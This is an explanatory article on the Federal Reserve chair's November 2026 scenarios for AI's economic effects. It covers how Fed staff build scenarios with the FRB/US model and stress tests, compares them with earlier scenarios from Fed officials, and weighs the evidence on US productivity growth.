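# The Federal Reserve's AI scenarios of November 2026

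## What Warsh said and where he said it

On 16 November 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a conference in San Francisco that the Fed's economists had begun to work out how artificial intelligence could affect the US economy. He described three possible paths. In the first, growth speeds up and both workers and investors gain. In the second, growth speeds up but some workers lose their jobs to AI. In the third, AI disappoints, share prices fall and the economy slows. He separately warned that AI gives new power to people who would attack critical infrastructure, such as electricity and payment systems.

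Warsh insisted that he was offering only scenarios. Each path is a worked-out "what if" and isn't presented as the most likely outcome. A forecast, by contrast, is what somebody expects to happen, usually given with a probability or a range.

### The Federal Reserve and its terms

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. A seven-seat Board of Governors in Washington oversees it, and twelve regional Reserve Banks, including San Francisco's, do much of its work. The system has more than 20,000 employees, according to the Miami Herald's *Warsh pledges to follow best of Fed's traditions* (2026). The scenarios come from the Board staff, a small part of that workforce. These Washington economists prepare analysis for policymakers but do not set policy.

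The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Fed's interest rate policy. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed and four of the other Reserve Bank presidents, who serve in rotation. Warsh chairs the committee but has one vote, so his view of AI does not by itself determine what the Fed does.

Congress gave the Fed a dual mandate of stable prices and maximum employment. The Fed takes stable prices to mean inflation of 2 percent a year. Warsh (2026) called that "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the annual central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He also named short-term interest rates as the main tool for reaching both goals. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive and slows spending, which restrains prices but also means fewer jobs. A lower rate has the opposite effects.

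Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and it links growth to jobs by simple arithmetic:

growth in output ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in labor productivity

Suppose, to use invented figures, that hours worked grow by 0.5 percent a year and productivity by 2 percent, so the economy grows by about 2.5 percent. If AI raises productivity growth to 3 percent and hours keep growing as before, the economy grows by 3.5 percent. But if hours shrink by 0.25 percent a year because firms need fewer people, the economy still grows by 2.75 percent, faster than before AI. Warsh's first two scenarios differ only in whether the job market worsens, since economic growth can be strong in both.

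Full employment means the lowest unemployment the economy can sustain without rising inflation. The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The Fed needs an estimate of it to judge whether its own rate is high or low. Nobody can observe either number, so economists infer them from how prices and jobs behave. A new technology may shift both numbers while economists are still using old estimates. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) described understanding such structural change as it happens as one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face.

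### The chairman and the conference

Warsh was a governor of the Fed from 2006 to 2011, the youngest in its history, after a career at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. He then joined Stanford University as a fellow of the Hoover Institution and a lecturer at the business school, and became a partner at the investment firm Duquesne Family Office. He took office as chairman on 22 May 2026 for a four-year term, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh, Chairman*.

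In June the Fed announced five task forces to examine how it conducts monetary policy. One, the Productivity and Jobs Task Force, advises the FOMC on AI and other new technologies, and the November conference was meant to give it evidence. Warsh has been careful about how much weight its advice will carry. "We're not outsourcing anything," he told a House committee in July. FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI 'hasn't displaced workers' so far, has boosted productivity* (2026) covered the testimony. At Jackson Hole he said the task forces' recommendations would not affect current interest-rate decisions.

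The Board and the San Francisco Fed hosted the event jointly. The agenda in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) allotted fifteen minutes to Warsh's opening remarks. Warsh then moderated two panels. The first, on how fast firms are taking up AI, had the chief executives of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the payments company Stripe and the lender Affirm. The second, on how AI will reshape the economy, had the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, Stanford's president Jonathan Levin, the MIT computing dean Dan Huttenlocher and Cecilia Rouse, who heads the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Mary Daly, the San Francisco Fed's president, led a third panel with the chief economist of the jobs site Indeed and the heads of a robotics company, a packaging-machinery maker and the health system Providence. The agenda paired the venture capitalist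 Marc Andreessen with the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo for the closing conversation.

The public could watch online, but attendance in the hall was by invitation. Governor Lisa Cook attended, along with venture capitalists, money managers, executives and economists, according to EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026), which relayed Reuters' reporting. The Reuters reporter found much of the exchange speculative.

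### The speech

Warsh (2026), in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, began by thanking Daly and saying that this was his first visit to a Reserve Bank as chairman. He said the day's aim was "to ask the right questions" and described the Fed's role toward AI as "neither advocacy nor opposition".

Warsh argued that AI might raise growth for longer than most new tools do, because it could "supercharge idea generation" and so change both the method and the speed of innovation. Most new tools raise output once. Firms adopt them and produce more, then growth returns to its old pace. If AI changed innovation across the economy, growth could stay well above its long-run average. He said US productivity growth had been reasonably strong in recent quarters, but "it hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

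Three scenarios followed. In the favorable one, AI raises productivity and the gains are "shared broadly across labor and the owners of capital". Real GDP growth (growth in output, adjusted for inflation) "rises persistently above its long-run average", and the country stays close to full employment. This scenario is the most demanding of the three because it requires all of these conditions at once.

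Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes him most fully on the other two scenarios. Warsh said an expansion driven by AI could bring "substantial labor market disruption", with some jobs "displaced, rather than complemented, by technology". Growth would still run above its long-run average, but unemployment could rise above the level consistent with full employment. He attributed this risk to automation and to labor market frictions, the obstacles that keep people who have lost a job from moving quickly into another.

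In the last scenario, after heavy investment and large stock-market gains, "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", and the economy would slow. Warsh expected "a more notable rise in unemployment" in this case, which seems to be a comparison with the displacement scenario. If so, he thought a failed AI boom would raise unemployment more, at least for a while, than a successful one that replaced workers. "In time, the economy would recover, but without the productivity gains," he said.

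Warsh discouraged people from treating the scenarios as a guide to what will happen. He said the staff were applying "stylized, model-based frameworks", meaning simplified models that include only a few factors, and that the results were "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Pringle (2026) quotes him in the *Fortune* article *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* as saying that many other outcomes could be drawn, "probably including one that will prove most accurate". Taken literally, this remark means Warsh thinks that what happens will probably match none of the three scenarios. It would therefore be a mistake to treat them as a complete list and divide the odds among them.

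Warsh had given a reason for this kind of caution in August, when he argued at Jackson Hole against regular forward guidance, the practice of telling markets in advance where interest rates are likely to go. If investors rely on the Fed's statements while the Fed looks to market prices for information, both can miss a turn in the economy. A forecast of AI's effects from the chairman would invite investors to trade on it in the same way. Scenarios let him discuss the subject with less risk of that, though he did not give this as his reason in San Francisco.

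Warsh's warning about risk was more general. "Great opportunities rarely come risk free," he said, and risks that policymakers overlooked could prove "highly disruptive and economically costly". He then turned to infrastructure, saying that the technology "empowers all, including bad actors" and that the Fed was therefore thinking especially about critical systems and their weak points.

Warsh said "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI". Rugaber (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, explained that President Trump prefers the name and issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to use it. In August Warsh still used the term "artificial intelligence", which he called "the 80-year-old name for the newest technology". Among AI researchers, "superintelligence" usually means a system that outdoes the best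 humans at nearly every intellectual task, but the Fed does not use the term in that sense. For example, the conference had a panel on what happens when businesses adopt SI, and its speakers ran companies that make packaging machinery or treat patients.

### What the headlines added

*Fortune* ran Pringle's article under a headline about "Wall Street-style contingencies" ranging from a growth boom to "bad actors attacking critical infrastructure". Two things in it go beyond what Warsh said.

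"Wall Street-style" is *Fortune*'s own description. Pringle supported it by citing Warsh's years at Morgan Stanley and large banks' habit of planning for a range of outcomes. Warsh used the word "contingencies" in a sentence about staff evaluating possible outcomes to generate scenarios. Contingency planning usually also includes deciding what to do if each outcome occurs, and he described no such decisions.

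The headline also presents the attack on infrastructure as one of the outcomes the staff are modeling. Warsh said the staff were modeling the three economic paths, but he said only that "we" were thinking of an attack on infrastructure. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) makes the same distinction. None of the reports shows that the staff have modeled an attack, and the speech is no evidence of whether they have or will.

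As of early December 2026, the Fed appears to have published no figures or probabilities for the three paths and no description of the models behind them. Readers cannot tell from the coverage how severe the bad scenarios are. Two economists could both accept the displacement scenario, one assuming unemployment of 5 percent and the other 10 percent, and nothing Warsh said would show either to be wrong. The time span is also missing, although a one-year slowdown and a five-year slowdown are very different problems for a central bank.

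The Fed publishes data on AI, including, as Pringle noted, how many firms of each size use it and how much AI-related investment contributes to the economy. Those figures track what is already happening. Other Fed officials have also set out AI scenarios. Governor Michael Barr described two in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), and a March speech from the Philadelphia Fed (2026) laid out three paths for productivity growth. Neither speech describes the Board staff's new work, so figures from them can't be assumed to apply to Warsh's scenarios.

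### How his account of AI changed

Warsh was enthusiastic about AI before the Senate confirmed him. In a December 2025 interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026), he called it "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes." He also argued that if AI lets the economy produce more, the Fed can keep rates lower without feeding inflation. In June, Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported that several of his colleagues doubted this.

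Warsh addressed one of November's concerns, the use of AI by hackers, at his confirmation hearing in April. Senators asked him about Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had alarmed banks because of what hackers might do with it. He answered that the Fed should be forward-looking about such models, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026).

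Warsh was optimistic about jobs when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 14 July. He called AI "a huge opportunity", said the United States was "likely to be a big winner", and said recent data showed that the technology "hasn't displaced workers at this point" and had perhaps made them a bit more productive. He promised more labor, more wages and more compensation "if this follows prior trends". But he then said that this shock was probably more significant than earlier ones, which weakens the case for relying on those trends. Asked about the next year or two, he would not say whether AI would add to the workforce or temporarily disrupt it.

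At Jackson Hole on 28 August, Warsh listed the open questions. He asked whether and when AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and whether the use of tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies sell their models' work, would be "complementary or competitive to labor". He also asked whether future models would need even more capital or help to find a cheaper way of building them, and what a token would eventually cost. His other question was how much of the surplus would go to the owners of scarce things such as chips and energy, and how much to ordinary businesses and consumers.

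Much of the November speech reads like a set of answers to that list. In the first scenario, productivity rises, AI complements labor and the surplus spreads. The second is the same except that AI does not complement labor. In the third, the productivity gains fail to arrive after investors have paid for them. Warsh had already given some background for this last case. He put annualized token sales at the two leading AI companies above $100 billion, more than six times the level of a year earlier. He attributed over half of the year's growth in business investment to the AI buildout, the spending on data centers, chips and power that AI requires. He also said he was watching the "second derivative" of investment and corporate earnings, which means whether their growth was speeding up or slowing down. Growth usually slows before a boom reverses, so anyone worried about a bust has good reason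 to watch this.

On 16 October, at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, Warsh shifted his emphasis to timing. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reported him as saying that central bankers had to recognize AI as a "shock" that was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side". Companies were already competing for chips, power and builders, but the extra goods and services that AI might make possible were still to come. He still expected the technology to create wealth eventually, but said the path there was "likely to be a very bumpy one".

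Rugaber observed that Warsh spent more time on the downsides in San Francisco than in his earlier speeches, and the record supports this. Warsh had declined to answer a question about displacement in July, but in November he presented it as a scenario with a stated effect on unemployment. He also described a stock-market bust, and nothing similar appears in reports of his July testimony. He did not mention inflation, which had dominated his remarks in Bangkok. It is less clear whether he has become more pessimistic, because he gave no odds for any outcome in July or November.

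Warsh's attitude to models may also have shifted. On taking office in May, he promised a Fed that would be "escaping static frameworks and models". Econbrowser's *A Technocratic Question for Fed Chair Warsh* (2026) asked what he could have meant, given how many kinds of dynamic model economists already use. Six months later he presented the output of "model-based frameworks". The two statements can be reconciled, since he had said at Jackson Hole that he wanted "more reliable models" and never proposed to do without them. Until the Fed publishes the staff's frameworks, it is impossible to judge whether they are any less static than the ones he complained about.

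## How central banks and Wall Street build scenarios

The Fed has not described the method behind its AI scenarios, but it has released decades of earlier ones. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026), in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, counted 1,265 scenarios in the staff's briefing papers and the records of FOMC meetings. The earliest dates from April 1968, when a staff director, Robert Solomon, outlined for the committee what would happen if confidence in the price of gold returned and if it did not. From the late 1990s the staff ran most of their scenarios on one model, FRB/US, the best-documented example of what Warsh called a "stylized, model-based framework".

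### From a story to a set of numbers

FRB/US is a set of equations that describe the US economy. The Board has used it since 1996, according to the Federal Reserve's *FRB/US model*. At its launch it had some 300 equations, of which about 50 described how households, firms and investors behave. In the presentation *Macro Modeling at the FRB*, Herbst (2018) called it the Board's main macroeconomic model and listed alternative scenarios among its uses.

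The staff start from a baseline, the path they think most likely. A large team works on it with several models and a good deal of judgment, while staff usually build an alternative scenario with one model and much less effort. They then work out how the scenario differs from the baseline. If the baseline already includes some gain from AI, that difference shows only what the scenario adds to that gain.

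Next they choose a shock, meaning an event that the baseline leaves out, and express it using the model's variables. FRB/US has no variable for AI, but it has one for multifactor productivity, the amount firms produce from given quantities of labor, capital and energy. Raising this once by 1 percent increases what the economy can produce but does not change its long-run growth rate. To represent Warsh's first scenario, in which growth stays above average, a modeler would have to raise it repeatedly. Adding a percentage point to annual growth for ten years would take forty quarterly increases of about a quarter of a percent.

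His other two scenarios need different inputs. *The FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) explains that share prices in the model equal expected corporate earnings, discounted at an interest rate that includes a risk premium. A modeler can therefore produce a stock-market fall by raising the premium or cutting expected earnings. Displacement is harder to represent, because the model counts all labor as total hours worked and has no separate occupations for AI to take over. The modeler would have to decide how far displacement raises the sustainable unemployment rate and enter that figure by hand.

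The model also needs a rule for how the Fed sets interest rates, usually a formula that moves the rate as inflation and output depart from their targets. The choice of rule can change the results a good deal. In the June 2019 Tealbook, a briefing book for an FOMC meeting, Fed staff explained that they had adopted a new rule that produced a substantially lower path for interest rates (Federal Reserve, 2019). That change alone would have made their projection for the economy materially stronger.

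Brayton and colleagues simulated a permanent 1 percent rise in multifactor productivity and let the formula set the interest rate. The economy's capacity rose at once, but output caught up only gradually because prices and wages in the model adjust slowly. The output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, fell by 0.8 percentage points at first, meaning that most of the new capacity lay idle. Inflation fell by 0.2 points and the Fed's interest rate by as much as 0.4 points. The gap closed after three to four years.

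So even a purely favorable surprise causes a few years of slack in FRB/US, and slack usually means higher unemployment. This matters for telling Warsh's first two scenarios apart. Unemployment could rise during an AI boom because AI has replaced workers, or because spending has not yet caught up with what firms can produce. Lower interest rates help much more with the second problem.

Modelers must also decide how people in the model form expectations. FRB/US has two main settings, in which people either understand how the whole model works or extrapolate from average historical relationships. The setting made little difference for the productivity shock. But when Brayton and colleagues raised the interest rate by 1 percentage point, the output gap fell by 0.4 points with extrapolation and only 0.1 with full understanding. The third AI scenario begins with investors changing their expectations,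 so its results could depend heavily on a setting like this.

Finally, the staff read off growth, unemployment and inflation and check them against the story. Herbst and colleagues found that growth and inflation generally moved in the same direction in scenarios about demand and in opposite directions in scenarios about supply. So if a run meant to show AI making firms more productive produced higher inflation, the modeler would probably have also added extra spending or made a mistake.

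### What the staff ran in earlier booms

In November 1999, near the peak of the dot-com boom, the staff ran scenarios resembling the first and third of Warsh's. They appeared in the Greenbook, the name before 2010 for the forecast part of the staff's briefing. The table shows real GDP growth, in percent, as reproduced by Herbst and colleagues.

| Year | Baseline | Productivity speeds up | Share prices fall 20 percent |
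|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

By the end of 2001, the economy would be nearly 3 percent larger than in the baseline if productivity sped up, and about 2 percent smaller if share prices fell. In the simple stock-market scenario, people spent less because their shares were worth less. In a June 2018 scenario of a financial correction, lenders also cut back credit, confidence fell and the Fed lowered its rate almost to zero. An AI bust modeled as in 1999 would probably look much milder than one modeled as in 2018, even with the same fall in share prices.

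The September 2018 Tealbook shows why the time span matters too. In one of its scenarios, "Faster wage growth, higher productivity", GDP grew by 4.0 percent in 2019, against 2.5 percent in the baseline. Growth was then slightly below the baseline in 2020 and well below it in 2021 and 2022, at 0.8 and 0.5 percent against 1.5 and 1.2. When the yearly figures are compounded to the end of 2024, the economy is almost exactly the same size as in the baseline. The scenario describes a temporary boom, but its first eighteen months alone would look like Warsh's favorable scenario.

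### The stress test

The Fed's best-known scenario is a hypothetical severe recession, which the Board uses every year to estimate whether large banks would keep enough capital to go on lending. In the severely adverse scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors around the world suddenly become much less willing to take risks. US share prices fall by about 58 percent in three quarters. Unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent at the end of 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027, house prices fall by 30 percent, and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. The Board publishes quarterly paths for 28 variables, so outsiders can see exactly how severe the recession is.

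The staff build this scenario in a different order from the ones for the FOMC. They first use published guides to set the rise in unemployment. A small stress-testing model then produces the GDP, household income, inflation and part of the interest-rate path that fit that rise. The loss of risk appetite ties the numbers together, but the staff don't derive the 10 percent unemployment rate from it. That is reasonable for a test that has to be severe every year, but it means the scenario is no evidence of how high unemployment would go if investors did become less willing to take risks.

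The staff could build an AI bust scenario by assuming that AI disappoints and using a model to estimate the resulting unemployment, or by choosing a level of unemployment and devising an AI disappointment to match. Warsh said the bust would bring "a more notable rise in unemployment" but did not explain whether that rise was a model result or an assumption.

The 2025 and 2026 tests suggest that a scenario depends heavily on the model used to build it. Unemployment rose by similar amounts, 5.9 percentage points in the 2025 scenario and 5.5 in the 2026 one, but GDP fell by 7.8 percent in the first and only 4.6 percent in the second. The Board used an updated version of the small model for 2026, which may account for much of the difference. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion, and their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to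 a low of 11.2, far above the required 4.5. The Board normally uses such results to help set each bank's capital requirement, but it has frozen the existing requirements until 2027.

### How far "Wall Street-style" fits

Pringle supported *Fortune*'s label by pointing to the "war room" that JPMorgan set up in January 2025 to analyze the policies Donald Trump had campaigned on. Bank of America and Citigroup reportedly created similar teams to support investors. These teams and the Board staff both consider more than one outcome, but their work has little else in common. The banks' teams had to interpret a new government's decisions, often within hours or days, while the Board staff are using models to study changes that could take years.

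Investment banks also do work that is closer to the Fed's. Their analysts often publish a base case, an optimistic case and a pessimistic one, sometimes with odds, because clients have to decide how much money to put at risk. Large banks also run recession scenarios through their own models, partly because the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires some of them to. Orrick's *FDIC and OCC release 2026 stress test scenarios* (2026) reports that two other federal regulators issued this year's scenarios on 12 February. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's scenarios apply to institutions with more than $250 billion in assets.

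The Fed's staff were giving the FOMC alternative scenarios in 1968, and regulators wrote some of the most elaborate scenarios used inside banks today. "Wall Street-style" is therefore a poor description of where the Fed's method comes from.

### Earlier AI scenarios from Fed officials

Warsh's three outcomes closely resemble scenarios that Governor Michael Barr had already presented. In February 2025, when he was the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Barr (2025) described two hypothetical scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of gradual adoption and one of very rapid adoption. A year later, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) added a third in which AI stalls.

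In Barr's gradual scenario, productivity grows at least about as fast as in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some occupations disappear and others emerge, unemployment may rise a little for a time, and real wages go up. In his rapid scenario, a "jobless boom", AI agents replace many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. Layoffs soar, and over time a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". In his third scenario, AI progress stops because developers run out of training data, electricity or capital. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and compared the danger to the railroad failures of the 1890s and the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks in the early 2000s.

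Barr also said predictions about AI ran "from the utopian to the apocalyptic" and cited a June 2025 article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Dallas Fed. Its title, *Advances in AI Will Boost Productivity, Living Standards over Time*, is on the hopeful side of that range.

Warsh's displacement scenario is much milder than Barr's, in which society would have to rethink the social safety net. Barr thought that if AI disappointed, the balance of risks would shift from the labor market to the financial sector, whereas Warsh emphasized a larger rise in unemployment. Both could be right, since a financial bust usually leads to job losses, but under Barr's account a central bank would look first at lenders and bond markets.

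The main new element in November was the involvement of Board staff, who Warsh said were generating scenarios with models. Barr had presented his scenarios as one governor's way of thinking about the subject, without model results. But Barr, unlike Warsh, said which scenario the evidence favored. He said research so far seemed "more consistent" with gradual adoption, though this didn't rule out the others.

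### Scenarios against a single forecast

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, has made the fullest case for publishing scenarios. His 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England recommended using more of them. In *Improving Fed communications*, Bernanke (2025) applied the argument to the Fed. Every quarter the Fed publishes what each of its 19 policymakers considers the most likely path for the economy and interest rates. The public and the press tend to treat the middle of these projections as an official view, and the Fed loses credibility when events turn out differently, "as they usually do".

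Bernanke's example was 2021, when the Fed expected high inflation to pass quickly. He thought the Fed should have kept that forecast as its main case but also explained why inflation might last and what it would do if it did. The public would have understood that the forecast was uncertain and would have had some warning of the rate increases. Other central banks, including those of the euro area, Australia, New Zealand and Sweden, already publish alternative scenarios. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada, facing unpredictable US tariffs, published two scenarios and no baseline forecast.

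The Fed's own record gives this some support. For each FOMC meeting between 2000 and the start of the pandemic, Herbst and colleagues checked whether the baseline or one of the alternative scenarios came closest to actual growth and inflation a year later. The baseline was closest only 16 percent of the time, and a random choice among the usual six or seven paths would have been closest about 14 percent of the time. The baseline did better than this suggests, because with half a dozen alternatives scattered around it, one will often land nearer the outcome by luck, and nobody knew beforehand which one. It is more impressive that some of the closest scenarios had the right story, such as a stock-market fall in February 2000 and "Housing Slump" in June 2006. But in the worst crises even the closest scenario badly missed the size of the change.

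When scenarios come without probabilities, policymakers still have to decide how much weight to give each one. They can't infer the weights from the number of good and bad scenarios. Herbst and colleagues found that the staff did not present more downside scenarios when they thought the risks to growth were mainly on the downside. Two of Warsh's three paths are bad for workers, but that is no reason to think a bad outcome is twice as likely as a good one.

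The staff can estimate probabilities. Brayton and colleagues ran FRB/US 1,000 times, each time adding shocks drawn at random from the model's past errors. In 70 percent of the runs, unemployment three years ahead was between 3.8 and 7.0 percent, compared with a baseline of 5.4 percent. This range reflects the kinds of shocks the economy has had before. If AI is unlike anything in the data, the range is too narrow by an unknown amount, which is a fair reason for leaving probabilities out.

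The same difficulty affects the scenarios, because economists estimate their models on a past without much AI. Fed staff have misjudged even ordinary changes in productivity. Employ America, a group that campaigns on economic policy, reports in *The Supply Problem in the Fed's Framework Part 2* that the staff projected long-run productivity growth of about 1.4 percent a year in December 2019, and that growth then ran about half a percentage point faster.

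A more serious problem for the AI scenarios lies in the way FRB/US represents production. Leaving out energy, its equation has this form:

output = A × capital^α × labor^(1 − α)

Here A stands for multifactor productivity, and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If firms pay for labor and capital according to what each adds to output, workers as a group receive the share 1 − α of income, however large A becomes. Brayton and colleagues based such numbers partly on how income was divided in the past. So if the staff represent AI only as a rise in A, wages rise with output in the long run. "Shared broadly" would then be an assumption of the model. To model an economy where most of the gain goes to the owners of capital, the staff would have to change α or use a different equation.

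The choice of scenarios also matters. Herbst and colleagues examined 168 staff briefings since 2000 and found that 88 percent covered at least three of the four combinations of higher or lower growth with higher or lower inflation. Warsh's three scenarios can't be sorted this way because he left inflation out. None of them has spending on chips and power pushing up prices before productivity improves, although he had described almost exactly that in Bangkok a month earlier.

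### Warsh's complaints about models and guidance

Warsh spent years criticizing the kind of analysis he now presents. In his April 2025 lecture *Commanding Heights*, Warsh (2025) listed the mistakes that he believed had led to high inflation, including the belief that "big, black-box DSGE models were anchored in reality". DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models derive the path of the economy from households and firms that plan ahead and face random shocks. He also said that policymakers who reveal their forecasts can become "prisoners of their own words".

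In a 2014 passage quoted by Econbrowser, he mistakenly called FRB/US one of "the foremost DSGE models". That same year, Brayton and colleagues contrasted it with most DSGE models, mainly because its design gives more weight to historical patterns in the data and less to economic theory. The mistake does not affect his main point, that the staff's forecast, which relies on the model, anchors the committee members' own forecasts. A set of scenarios with no favorite among them would be a weaker anchor.

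At his confirmation hearing in April 2026, Warsh told senators that the Fed needed better models, updated for AI, and that "we don't have a long time to do new studies", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*. The November scenarios may be an early product of that effort, although he did not present them as one.

Warsh and Bernanke both think the Fed tied itself too closely to one view of inflation in 2021, but they draw opposite lessons. Bernanke thinks much of a scenario's value comes from the reaction function, the statement of what the Fed would do if the scenario came true. Warsh rejected this at Jackson Hole, arguing that economists do not understand the economy well enough to commit to such a rule and that publishing forecasts to illustrate one "works better in theory than in practice". His AI scenarios therefore come with no interest-rate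 response and no published baseline.

The staff need a rule for interest rates, because a model like FRB/US won't run without one, and the rule they chose helps determine how much unemployment rises in the bad scenarios. If the work goes into the Tealbook, outsiders may not see it until about 2032. By April 2026 the Fed had released only the briefings from 2020 and earlier, a lag of about six years.

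## The first scenario: faster growth with gains widely shared

Standard growth accounting shows what the favorable scenario would require. Economists split growth in output per hour into two sources:

growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in multifactor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour worked

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose α is 0.4, capital per hour grows by 1.5 percent a year and multifactor productivity grows by 0.9 percent. Labor productivity then grows by 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 percent. AI could add to either source of growth. *AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that firms can add AI as another kind of capital, or use it to get more out of the labor and capital they already have.

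For the total to reach 2.5 percent, multifactor productivity would have to grow by 1.9 percent a year, or capital per hour by 4 percent. Faster capital growth is hard to sustain because capital would have to grow faster than output every year, so investment would take a growing share of the economy's spending. Growth that stays high for decades therefore has to come mostly from multifactor productivity.

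An extra percentage point of annual growth would make output per hour about 10 percent higher after ten years. Starting from 100, it would reach about 116 at 1.5 percent growth and about 128 at 2.5 percent. Some economists expect an increase of about this size. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), quoted Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, as predicting a rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. He does not expect the 10 percent a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

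The scenario also requires low unemployment, which faster productivity growth doesn't guarantee because spending can lag behind capacity, as it did in the FRB/US simulation. If productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year and the hours people want to work grow by 0.4 percent, inflation-adjusted spending must grow by about 2.9 percent to keep everyone employed. If spending grows by only 1.9 percent, firms need about 0.6 percent fewer hours each year. Cook (2025) warned in *Opening Remarks on Productivity Dynamics* that capacity could expand too rapidly and leave slack in the labor market.

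### US productivity and AI's part in it

US productivity growth has already picked up. The December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour at nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it grew 2.4 percent. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. The recent pace is therefore much faster than that of the 2010s but only about equal to the long-run average, and Warsh's scenario requires growth above that average.

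One strong quarter proves little, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures so much. It first put growth in the third quarter at 3.6 percent. In August, it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. It must have lowered that figure since, because otherwise 4.9 percent would not be the highest since 2020.

Most researchers credit AI with little of the pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Fed's Board, judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and thought the pickup came mostly from things that predated generative AI. The timing supports them. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on what Warsh's task force should do, output per hour sped up after 2023, before the boom in AI investment, so the new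 equipment arrived too late to have caused the pickup.

Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He estimates that productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since then. That makes it about 4 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate of 1.5 percent, so AI would account for a little over a tenth of the improvement. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he found no gain in multifactor productivity behind the growth of 2024 and 2025, and a decline in 2026.

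Frey (2026) was also skeptical in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, citing a San Francisco Fed productivity measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder and that rose just 0.2 percent over 2025. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it did find gains of about 30 percent in two uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

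If AI were already raising productivity across the economy, the gains should appear first in the industries that can use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, had the fastest productivity growth. But growth in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time, so the most exposed industries may have been growing faster even before AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen suggested that a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster doesn't make the firm 10 percent more productive if the work is then held up at another stage.

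Economists have other explanations for the pickup. Cook pointed to the labor shortages after the pandemic, when restaurants adopted online ordering and shops installed more self-checkout machines. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026) that firms had invested heavily in equipment and research, and that workers who stay longer in a job get better at it. Some of that investment may well be in AI.

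AI's contribution could also be larger than estimated. The national accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have to infer its effect. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* linked AI to higher productivity in its main model, but the result weakened under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. Soto and colleagues noted that statisticians often miss spending on the training and reorganization that accompany a new technology. Statisticians also struggle to measure output in services when prices fall. Most of this research predates the third-quarter figures. It is good evidence that AI didn't start the pickup, but much weaker evidence about how much AI was adding by the autumn of 2026.

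### How much AI could add by doing existing work

Many predictions of AI's effect start from individual tasks. They rely on Hulten's theorem, by which a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of costs. For AI the calculation is usually:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average saving on those tasks × labor's share of costs

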